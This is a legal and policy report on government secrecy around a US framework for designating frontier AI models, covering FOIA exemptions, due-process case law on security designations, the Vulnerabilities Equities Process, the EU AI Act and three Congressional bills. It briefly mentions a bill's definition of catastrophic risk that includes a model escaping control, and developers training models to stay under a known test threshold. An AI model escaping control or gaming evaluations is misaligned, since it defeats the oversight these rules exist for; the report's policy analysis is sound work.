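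For Exemption 3, ONCD cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law keeps secret the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that others share with the government, such as descriptions of a software flaw or a way to block an attack. The government wrote the framework itself, and a procedure for submitting AI models is neither a threat indicator nor a defensive measure. The exemption might cover a passage that repeated a company's technical details, but it seems unlikely to cover all seven pages.

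One question under Exemption 5 is whether the framework is still part of an internal debate. The privilege for policy deliberations protects advice that officials give before a decision, so that they can speak candidly, but it generally does not protect the decision itself. In 1975 the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* that agencies must disclose the final positions they apply, partly to prevent a body of "secret law". ONCD's document has a date and a title, and the White House called it complete.

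Under executive privilege, an agency can withhold a record in its own files if the record reveals confidential communications with the President or his closest advisers. This privilege is stronger than the privilege for deliberations because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request for the framework. He oversimplified when he told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege".

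Even so, a federal judge in Washington rejected a similar claim in 2013, in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State*. President Obama had signed an unclassified directive on foreign aid, which the government circulated among agencies as policy but refused to publish. The judge ordered its release because officials were using it to run the government rather than to advise the President. The case for releasing the framework looks stronger because officials also shared it with private companies. Sharing a document outside the government usually gives up any privilege in it, and a company negotiating over its own product does not count as an internal adviser.

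#### The draft order

Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order much better. Officials wrote the draft before President Trump had signed an order, and ONCD said it included a discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law. Protect Democracy will probably lose its bid for this document.

Protect Democracy had asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and ONCD offered only this draft, from nine days before the signing. Either the four agencies have no later document that identifies their authority, or the search missed one. ONCD also listed no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had specifically asked for them. FOIA lets a requester challenge the adequacy of a search as well as the exemptions.

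#### The messages about trusted partners

ONCD's best argument for secrecy concerns the names in the 28 messages. It says the names came from customer lists, which companies normally keep private. Developers may hesitate to hand over information if rivals can then request it. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the order's confidentiality protections as critical for developers worried about disclosure requests.

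But the government partly chose the partners itself. Exemption 4 covers only information the government obtained from others, which could include a company's customer list but not the government's own decisions about which customers may use a model. ONCD could also black out the names and release the rest, such as the dates, the number of partners, the model concerned and any reasons for accepting or rejecting a customer. A judge might accept that nothing useful can be separated if the messages contain only names and greetings, but they run to 46 pages and may contain more.

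The messages begin on 25 June, five weeks before the framework was complete, when the public did not yet know of any finished test for covered models. News broke the same day that officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. According to Bot Mutiny, the government was telling AI companies which partners it had cleared. This supports what Sam Altman told his staff, that officials were approving customers, over the milder public version, that OpenAI had only shared its list. One of the 28 records is a letter from Commerce. It could be Howard Lutnick's 26 June letter to Anthropic, parts of which the press has already quoted, but nothing public confirms this.

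Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims by 6 November. The judge can ask ONCD for sworn explanations, or read the records privately before deciding. The framework is only seven pages long, so the judge could easily read it privately and quickly settle whether releasing the whole text could harm national security.

### Does the secrecy favour large developers?

Stan and the coalition both argue that it does. The three developers that commented on the draft had a chance to change rules that would apply to them. The companies at the August meeting can plan their staffing, security and launch dates around the final version, while competitors that weren't there have to rely on press reports. The coalition warned of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

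The argument has limits. The framework reportedly applies only to state-of-the-art closed models, which few small companies build, and its burdens fall on the developers that saw the draft. No small developer has publicly shown that it lost business because it couldn't read the document. Nvidia, which has an interest in open models, also attended the August meeting, although it is not a small company.

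Smaller companies probably have more to lose as users of these models than as builders of them. A security start-up that becomes a trusted partner can work with a powerful new model before its rivals can. One that doesn't know how to qualify can't prepare an application, or tell whether officials turned it down for a good reason. Customers are affected too, since they may not know whether their supplier has early access. Protect Democracy raised both concerns in its complaint, and added that officials might favour particular companies or countries.

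An official said the administration was consulting "many more" companies, which partly answers the charge of favouritism. But the official did not name them or say whether they would see the text. The official said this on 3 August, before the meeting from which officials largely excluded smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan. Even if the consultation were wide, the government would still decide who gets to read the rules.

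Consulting more companies also weakens the security argument for withholding the framework. Each extra reader could leak it, and a foreign intelligence service could obtain it more easily from dozens of companies than from a few government offices. Publication would let smaller developers plan with the same information as the August attendees. It would also let outsiders ask for changes, though it would not undo the influence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had on the draft.

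## What courts have required the government to tell companies

A designated company has a stronger claim to an explanation than an outsider such as Protect Democracy, because it can rely on the Constitution as well as FOIA. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away a person's liberty or property without "due process of law", and corporations count as persons for this purpose. Since 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, has been working out what due process requires for security designations. Before deciding, officials must normally tell the target what they intend to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but they can withhold classified evidence.

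### The terrorist-designation cases

The rule comes from cases about alleged terrorist groups. When the Secretary of State designates a foreign terrorist organisation, the group loses access to its money in American banks. Congress gave these groups no right to see the evidence or comment on it, but in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that the Constitution gave them that right, even though the property at stake was a small bank account.

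The State Department argued that national security justified waiting until after the designation to notify the group. The judges accepted that security could justify withholding classified material, but said the Secretary could delay the whole process only by showing why early notice would cause harm in the particular case. They also refused to treat the lack of early notice as harmless. They had no reason to think the group could have changed the Secretary's mind, but because it never had the chance to try, they could not assume it would have failed.

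In 2010 the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran won a similar case after the State Department refused to remove it from the list of foreign terrorist organizations. The group had submitted evidence, but it saw the unclassified part of the Department's file only after the decision was final. The judges found this inadequate because the group could not rebut material it had not seen. They left the designation in force while the Department reconsidered. When the Department still had not decided two years later, the court gave it four months to do so, and the Department then removed the group. The group had also lobbied hard in Washington, so its chance to rebut the unclassified material may not have been the reason.

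### Ralls and the Oregon wind farms

In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson applied the same rule to an ordinary business deal. She also dissented in Anthropic's Washington case this year.

Ralls was an American company whose two Chinese owners were executives in the Sany group, a Chinese maker of wind turbines. In March 2012, Ralls bought four companies with rights to build wind farms in Oregon, in and around airspace that the Navy used for training and bombing. In July, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. In September, President Obama ordered it to sell the companies within 90 days. Neither CFIUS nor Obama told Ralls what the threat was or showed it any evidence. The government later conceded that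 other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace.

Ralls's protected interest was its property, including land-use rights, permits and contracts to sell power, valued in the court record at $6 million. The government argued that Ralls had bought these knowing that the President might cancel the deal, and had given up its chance to ask for approval first. Henderson rejected both arguments, reasoning that the rights had become Ralls's under state law when the sale closed, and that the government could not weaken them by announcing in advance that it might take them away.

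To decide how much process a person is due, courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs three things:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the safeguards.

Henderson set out this test but did not go through its factors one by one. She relied on the terrorist-designation cases, which she thought "precisely on point". Gent (2016), in an *Oregon Law Review* note, argued that the court had misapplied the test. The result is still easy to defend under the test. Ralls had millions of dollars at stake and had to guess what objection it was answering, while handing over unclassified papers would have been a small burden on the government.

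Ralls had already filed a 25-page notice, given officials a presentation and answered their questions. Henderson held that this was not enough because Ralls could not address concerns that nobody had described to it. But she also held that the President did not have to reveal his thinking on sensitive questions, and that a fair procedure at CFIUS would satisfy his own obligation too. She sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and respond. The two sides settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the wind farms had been a threat.

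### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Most of the newer rulings concern the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to China's armed forces. Companies have brought due process claims about what they could see and answer before the decision to list them. They have also brought claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which can challenge the government's reasons as "arbitrary and capricious" or lacking enough evidence.

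#### Xiaomi

In January 2021, the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi without explanation. The law then in force would have required Americans to sell their Xiaomi shares. Xiaomi learned the reasons only after it sued and the government produced a two-page memo. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the memo misquoted the law, cited two facts and then simply declared that Xiaomi met the criteria.

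The first fact was that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and AI, which the Pentagon called essential to modern military operations. Contreras answered that every phone maker was doing the same, and that the same reasoning would cover any Chinese company whose technology had a military use. The second was that Xiaomi's founder had won a government award for "Outstanding Builders of Socialism". More than 500 entrepreneurs had received it, including the maker of a well-known chilli sauce. Contreras blocked the designation in March, six weeks after Xiaomi sued. The Pentagon agreed in May to remove the company from its list, according to *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021).

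The Pentagon's current list is based on a broader law, section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. It now covers companies in "close formal or informal association" with various Chinese state bodies. But since December 2024, Congress has required the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company it names.

#### WuXi AppTec

A published justification can be as short as one sentence. That is all the Department of Defense gave for listing WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, in its *Notice of Chinese military companies operating in the United States* (2026). It said that one Chinese state body indirectly owned WuXi, and that the company had indirect links to a defence-science agency and the army. WuXi had requested the reasoning in May under the Freedom of Information Act and received no answer in time. On 8 June it wrote to dispute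 all three claims, and hours later the department posted the list.

WuXi first saw the 23-page internal report behind the sentence after it sued. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the report with its sources. WuXi shares had made up 5.32% of a Chinese state fund's portfolio, but the Pentagon believed that the fund owned 5.32% of WuXi. WuXi calculated that the fund's stake was worth about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company.

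The other two findings relied on a Chinese government table of approved drug studies. The report described WuXi as running studies in partnership with Chinese universities and a military hospital, but the table listed it only as an outside laboratory. The same table gave the University of Michigan a more central role, and Boasberg said the Pentagon's logic "would make a member of the Big Ten a Chinese military company". On 7 August he suspended the designation, but the Pentagon can list WuXi again if it gives accurate reasons.

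The published sentence contained no percentage, study or source, so WuXi had almost nothing to correct. Someone at the company could probably have spotted the mistake about the fund within minutes of reading the report. None of the material at issue seems to have been secret, since the Pentagon identified no classified intelligence in the case.

#### Hesai and DJI

The government initially won its cases against Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones. The D.C. Circuit partly reversed those decisions in August 2026, in two opinions issued four days apart, both by Judge Bradley Garcia.

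In the later case, *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) held that the Pentagon had violated due process. Harm to a company's reputation triggers due process protection only if the company also loses some legal right, a test lawyers call "stigma-plus". Garcia traced the test to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief had put up notices in liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a named woman. The notices shamed her and also took away a right that everyone else had. Hesai met this test because it had lost the right to compete for certain government contracts, and it did not need to name a contract it wanted.

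The Pentagon argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties to China, for example by moving assets into new firms. Garcia found no specific evidence that Hesai would do so, and noted that Hesai had already been on the list. The Pentagon also argued that its failure to give notice was harmless because Hesai had not said what it would have submitted. Garcia gave the same answer as the judges in 2001. Five weeks later, different judges on the same court found a lack of advance notice harmless in Anthropic's case. Anthropic had replied after the decision, and the earlier cases treat a reply at that stage as too late.

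DJI lost its due process claim because of how its lawyers framed it. They argued only that the label had largely shut DJI out of its business, which is one of the two ways to pass the stigma-plus test. Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, noted that DJI was still the market leader after several years on the list. DJI had also mentioned its exclusion from Pentagon contracts but built no argument on it, so the court treated the point as forfeited.

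DJI also failed to show that the Pentagon had too little evidence of Chinese state support. The Pentagon had relied on a news article about subsidies for companies with a certain official status, which DJI had. The article did not state outright that DJI was receiving these subsidies, but Garcia thought this was a reasonable inference. DJI complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen or Nissan, which it said had the same status. Garcia replied that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before naming one.

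Hesai won but stayed on the list. Garcia sent the matter back to the Pentagon and left the designation in force, as the court had done in the terrorist cases. The Pentagon had already listed Hesai again in June. The consequences of listing are also growing. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that from next year contractors will be unable to supply the Pentagon with certain products that include listed companies' goods or services.

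### Evidence that only the judge sees

DJI won on one point, about a secret finding. The Pentagon's report had a section on how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, but everything except the heading was blacked out in DJI's copy. The Pentagon had given the trial judge an unredacted copy, which he did not read. He upheld the finding using other parts of the report and arguments from the government's lawyers. Garcia ruled that a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency actually had. The blacked-out section might have been unrelated to the facts the lawyers were stressing.

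The trial judge can now read the section. Section 1260H, like the procurement law the Pentagon used against Anthropic in Washington, lets the government show judges classified evidence "ex parte and in camera", meaning without the other side present and in private. The agency files a redacted version for the company and the public, and a complete one for the judge, who can check that the secret passages exist and support the decision.

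A judge who reads secret evidence alone may not notice its errors. Boasberg could catch the error about WuXi because the company had seen the report and worked out what a 5.32% stake would have cost. A judge reading a secret report on an AI model's hacking skills would not have the developer there to explain, for instance, that the testers had used an outdated version. One remedy is to let the company's lawyers read the material if they have security clearances and promise not to share it with their client. Garcia let the trial judge decide whether DJI or its lawyers should have some access.

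Another remedy is an unclassified summary, which describes the substance of the secret evidence without the details that need protection. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, held that the Treasury should have offered an Oregon charity either a summary or access to the evidence for a lawyer with a security clearance. It reasoned that an unclassified summary could not harm national security. The charity still lost on this point because the court thought neither measure would have changed the outcome.

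The D.C. Circuit has not gone as far. In Ralls, Judge Henderson repeated that due process does not require the disclosure of classified information, and she did not order a summary. This leaves unclear what the government must disclose when all the important evidence is secret. In its 2010 terrorist-designation case, the court said it had never had to decide whether a designation could depend critically on evidence the target had not seen, because the unclassified evidence had always been enough to support the designation.

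Courts in the TikTok litigation avoided deciding whether the government could rely on secret evidence. A law passed in April 2024 required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. When TikTok sued, the government defended the law partly with classified filings. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law that December, stating that it had relied only on the public record, and the Supreme Court did the same in January 2025. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the Court's decision not to rely on the classified filings, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

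In the TikTok case, the government won in both courts on its public explanation that China could collect Americans' data and secretly manipulate what they saw. TikTok was challenging an act of Congress, so the rules on what an agency must disclose before a designation did not apply. Still, the case is a useful example for officials who fear they cannot defend a security decision without using secrets.

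### When the state secrets privilege ends a case

The government can also ask a court to exclude secret evidence altogether. The Supreme Court set the rules for this "state secrets privilege" in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. If there is, neither side can use the evidence, however much the government's opponent needs it.

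The crash report became public decades later. It described poor maintenance, and the families argued that it had never contained real secrets. The courts refused to reopen the case.

A case can usually continue without the excluded evidence. It ends if the company cannot prove its claim without the secrets, if the government needs them for a valid defence, or if any trial would risk revealing them. Sometimes neither side wins, as in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute between two contractors and the Navy over a cancelled stealth aircraft. The contractors' main defence depended on secrets about stealth technology, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit.

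The state secrets privilege is less useful to the government in designation cases, because excluding its secret evidence could leave it with too little to justify the decision. The government usually does better to show that evidence to the judge alone. A developer that asks only for the unclassified evidence should also be fairly safe from the privilege, because its claim does not depend on secrets. The privilege is more likely to block a claim that officials acted in retaliation, because the government could argue that its real reasons were classified and that it could not defend itself without them.

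### How far judges should defer

The government argues that judges should rarely second-guess its security decisions because officials see intelligence from many sources, and a detail that looks trivial to a judge may matter to someone who knows the rest. Officials are also predicting what an adversary might do, which nobody can prove in advance, and people could die if they guess wrong. It also argues that the President and Congress, unlike judges, answer to voters.

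Courts largely defer to the government's national-security judgments. In the WuXi case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called its review "extremely deferential". In a 1999 terrorism case, the D.C. Circuit was willing to check whether a group was foreign and engaged in terrorism, but not whether it threatened national security. After DJI lost in the trial court in 2025, the law firm White & Case warned clients that they would need the right factual record and early preparation to overcome strong deference.

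The case against deference is that it removes the last check on the government's secret reasons, which the public cannot criticise and the company cannot correct. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treated the Xiaomi ruling as an example of judges stopping an abuse of the national-security argument. The Pentagon's errors about Xiaomi and WuXi suggest that officials sometimes take less care when they don't expect an informed reader.

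Boasberg deferred to the Pentagon on how dangerous a given tie to China's military would be, but not on whether its report had described its sources correctly. Similarly, a judge could let the NSA decide how much hacking ability is too much for an AI model, while still checking that the agency tested the right model and that the score exceeded the threshold. The judge would have to see the secret results to make those checks, but wouldn't need expertise in cyber warfare.

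### What an AI developer could claim

A company labelled a supply chain risk has the clearest case, because the label harms its reputation and formally excludes it from government work. Garcia found that combination sufficient for Hesai, and Judge Lin reached the same conclusion about Anthropic in California nine days later.

It is harder to tell whether Commerce's June export order deprived Anthropic of property. Valid contracts are property, as Henderson noted, so Anthropic could have cited its agreements with paying customers. The government could reply that, under an old Supreme Court rule, nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. That reply is stronger for contracts with customers abroad than for contracts with customers in the United States, who also lost access.

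The government would also argue that it had to act quickly. Courts have let officials act first in emergencies, such as when officials seized a yacht that its owner could have moved or hidden. If officials believed that Fable 5 was giving attackers a weapon, waiting weeks for a written reply would have been unreasonable. But an emergency only justifies postponing the explanation. Commerce could have suspended access on Friday and sent Anthropic its unclassified evidence the following week.

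The "covered frontier model" label gives a developer the weakest claim. The label does not exclude the developer from anything, so the developer would have to show that the stigma had largely shut it out of its line of business, which DJI could not show. A formal exclusion, such as an agency's refusal to buy covered models that had not gone through government review, would strengthen the claim. The executive order's statement that it creates no enforceable rights would not defeat a constitutional claim.

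Joining a voluntary scheme can weaken a claim, because a developer that agrees to delay a release will struggle to argue that the government took something from it. A court might consider how free the choice was. Ralls sent CFIUS its "voluntary" notice only after hearing that the Pentagon would otherwise start a review itself. Declining to join should not hurt a company's legal position. CFIUS's rules allowed companies to seek approval before or after a deal, and Henderson held that Ralls had not lost its rights by failing to ask first. A company that only hopes to become a trusted partner probably has no protected interest, because the order doesn't entitle any company to be chosen.

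Ralls also matters where Congress has restricted ordinary review, as it has in export law. The takeover statute stated that the President's actions "shall not be subject to judicial review". Henderson read this as barring review of his final decision but not of the procedure leading up to it, because courts require clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant to bar a constitutional claim. The export statute's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act is less sweeping, so a due process claim should survive it. But the trial judge in Ralls dismissed the company's claims that Obama had exceeded his powers and treated it unequally, and the company did not appeal those rulings.

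The Ralls opinion may help companies challenge orders that the government withdraws before a court can rule. CFIUS's order against Ralls lasted only 57 days before President Obama's order replaced it. Judge Henderson allowed the challenge to continue because such orders are always too short-lived for full review and Ralls might well face another. Anthropic could argue that it might face another order too, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick kept the right to reimpose his controls. Arguing that such orders are always too short-lived for review would be harder, because CFIUS's orders expire by law within about 90 days, whereas Commerce chose to end its order after 18 days.

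Delay is the biggest practical problem. Xiaomi and WuXi each won within two months of suing, but both relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which a company cannot use in this way against an export order. Hesai waited 22 months from its second designation for a ruling on due process, and won only a new decision by the same department. Developers replace their leading models several times in that period.

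## Published criteria with secret details: existing rules and US bills

Xiaomi and WuXi had to sue to find out why the Pentagon had listed them. A government can avoid some of these lawsuits by publishing its criteria before it applies them and keeping secret only the sensitive facts of each case. Since 2017, the United States has done this for decisions about which software flaws to reveal and which to keep for spying. The European Union has public rules for designating AI models, and three proposals in Congress would create public rules for American models.

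### Which software flaws the government reveals

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the US government's procedure for deciding what to do when an agency discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software. The agency can tell the maker, who can then fix the flaw for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers, hoping that nobody else finds it. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in a decision.

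The procedure dates from 2010, but for years the public could not read it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the document under FOIA in 2014 and got a redacted copy the next year. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England, spread using a hacking tool that the NSA had reportedly built and lost. The White House released a full charter that November. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributes the release partly to allegations that major attacks had exploited flaws the government had kept secret.

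The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* identifies the deciding body, the Equities Review Board, and the ten departments and agencies with seats on it. They include the CIA and the Pentagon, but also Commerce, the Treasury and Homeland Security, which have more reason to want flaws fixed. The NSA acts as secretariat. The charter sets out these steps:

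1. The agency that finds a flaw submits it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. Other agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, the board looks for a consensus and votes if it can't find one.
4. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker within seven business days where possible. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the flaw every year.

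An annex lists the questions the board must consider. Those about defence include how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. Others concern the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations, and whether the agencies could get the same benefit another way. The board also considers how the government's relations with companies and allies would suffer if its knowledge of the flaw came out. The charter assigns no weights to these questions and sets no passing score.

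Under the charter, some flaws never reach the board, either because an agreement with an outside partner restricts disclosure or because they involve sensitive operations. The details of these exceptions are in a classified annex. In Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, EFF lawyer Andrew Crocker welcomed the charter's new detail about agencies and criteria. But exceptions for outside agreements can matter. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

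Outsiders also can't tell how the board applies its criteria in ordinary cases. A 2019 law requires annual reports on the process. According to the text reproduced by congress.wiki, each report must have an unclassified appendix giving the number of flaws the government disclosed through the process and the number of those it knows the makers have patched. The first appendix to become public covered 2023 and reported 39 disclosures. It did not give the number of flaws withheld, so 39 could be nearly everything the board considered or a small fraction of it. In 2015, the NSA said that it disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not give the total number.

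Even with these gaps, the charter weakens the case for withholding the AI framework. An unknown software flaw is among the most sensitive things the NSA holds, since publishing it could make it useless within days. The White House still published the board's membership, deadlines and criteria without revealing any flaws. Officials could argue for keeping the AI threshold and test secret, because a developer could train a model to stay under a known threshold, whereas a software maker can't do much with the VEP's criteria. But that argument doesn't justify withholding the framework itself.

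The charter covers flaws that are "newly discovered and not publicly known", with no exception for those that an AI model finds. If the NSA uses Mythos to discover a flaw in commercial software, the board should normally get to consider it.

### The 2024 memorandum on AI and national security

President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, with a long public text and a classified annex. The annex dealt with additional sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The public text assigned the testing of frontier models to particular agencies:

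- The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, would be developers' main contact in government and would run voluntary tests before and after release.
- The NSA would develop classified tests of how far a model could help with offensive hacking, within 120 days.
- The Energy Department would do the same for nuclear and radiological risks.

The public could read in 2024 that the NSA would run secret hacking tests, and what those tests were for. The memorandum set no threshold and gave the NSA no power to designate a model, so it raised fewer questions about fairness to individual companies than Executive Order 14409 does. A public companion document listed which uses of AI it prohibited for national-security agencies and which needed extra safeguards.

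On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the memorandum. Three days later he told officials to review the policies made under it. His June 2026 memorandum now directs how defence and intelligence agencies adopt AI. Of the 2024 testing arrangements, the NSA's secret hacking tests have the clearest successor in Executive Order 14409. Section 3 of that order does not include the civilian centre's role as the main contact.

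### Designation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a category that resembles the covered frontier model. It covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, that pose "systemic risk". Such risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the Act's preamble mentions offensive hacking as one of the dangers. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

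#### The threshold and the other criteria

Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this when developers have used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. A common estimate of that number for language models is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, almost four times the European threshold.

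The developer can calculate this before training begins, so it can learn that its model will qualify without waiting for a government test. Publishing the threshold also doesn't reveal which abilities worry officials. But computing power is a rough guide to danger. A developer with better methods could train a strong hacking model below the threshold, and a much larger model might be poor at hacking. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold as technology improves.

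The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must then consider seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computing power used in training;
- the types of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks, along with the model's autonomy, adaptability and access to tools;
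- its reach among businesses, presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

#### Notification, objections and reassessment

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notification, the developer can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it must provide evidence. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category.

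A developer whose model the Commission has designated using Annex XIII can ask for reassessment six months after the decision, but must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. Six months is a long wait for a product that may have been replaced by then, though the developer knows when it can ask and what kind of argument it needs.

General EU law adds some protection. EU institutions must give reasons for their decisions and hear people before taking measures that would harm them. A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision addressed to it, normally within two months. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline for the first version.

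These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The AI Act is a safety law, so it can't settle how open an intelligence agency should be. It excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and it leaves national security to member states. The Commission also has no secret hacking tools to protect. Still, the Commission uses published criteria to regulate companies that also deal with the NSA, for some of the same dangers.

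*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports signs of a consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The dispute in Washington, however, is mostly about what the government discloses, and a law could easily cover companies' disclosures while neglecting the government's.

### The three proposals in Congress

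*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
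| Lead sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| How the government can stop a model | By blocking one it finds dangerous | By refusing the approval needed for release | By an order from the Commerce Secretary |
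| Standard | No binding federal safety standards | The conditions for a licence | Federal safety standards, and whether the danger seems unacceptable |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, which Jay Obernolte's office announced on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the July text would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

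The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by a public threshold of 10^26 training calculations. This is ten times the European threshold, and Llama 3.1 would fall well below it. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review these thresholds at least every two years and publish each decision and the basis for it. Changes would take effect at least 180 days after publication. All regulations under the bill would go through public notice and comment. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, even though better training methods may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

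The July text also defines catastrophic risk, the danger it is meant to prevent, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain harmful acts without human oversight, or a model escaping control. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is not publicly available. Under that wording, Anthropic's finding that other public models could reproduce the June demonstration against Fable 5 would have been relevant. The general test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to judgement.

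The July text has a useful rule on redactions, though it applies to companies. A developer may black out parts of its published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the kind of material it removed, justify the removal, keep the original for five years and send the Under Secretary a full copy. ONCD gave a requester much less when it withheld its entire seven-page framework.

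Another provision suits the trusted-partner stage. A developer that releases a model only under confidentiality obligations imposed for security reasons can delay its public report until it releases the model without those obligations. It must still send the report to Commerce by the time the confidential release begins. By contrast, the secrecy of the classified NSA benchmark has no publicly known end point.

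Commerce could also suspend a model's development or deployment, as Policy Gradients explains. Reasons and appeals would matter most to a company in that situation. The duties to publish a basis for thresholds and to invite comments on regulations would not, by themselves, require officials to explain why they had stopped a particular model.

#### The MONITOR Act

Schiff's bill would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A White House official insisted in July that OpenAI had needed no permission to release GPT-5.6, so the bill would change the law more than it would change current practice.

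Licensing would give the government more power over developers, but it would also make the government's decisions easier to challenge, because each refusal would have a date, a responsible agency and a legal basis. When an official informally asks a company to wait, there may be no document to appeal against.

#### The SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside developers' companies and test models before the developers used them internally or released them. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

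The draft would let CAISI require developers to "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Developers would know the limits they had specified, but they might still disagree with the government about whether a model had crossed them, especially if officials measured progress with secret tests.

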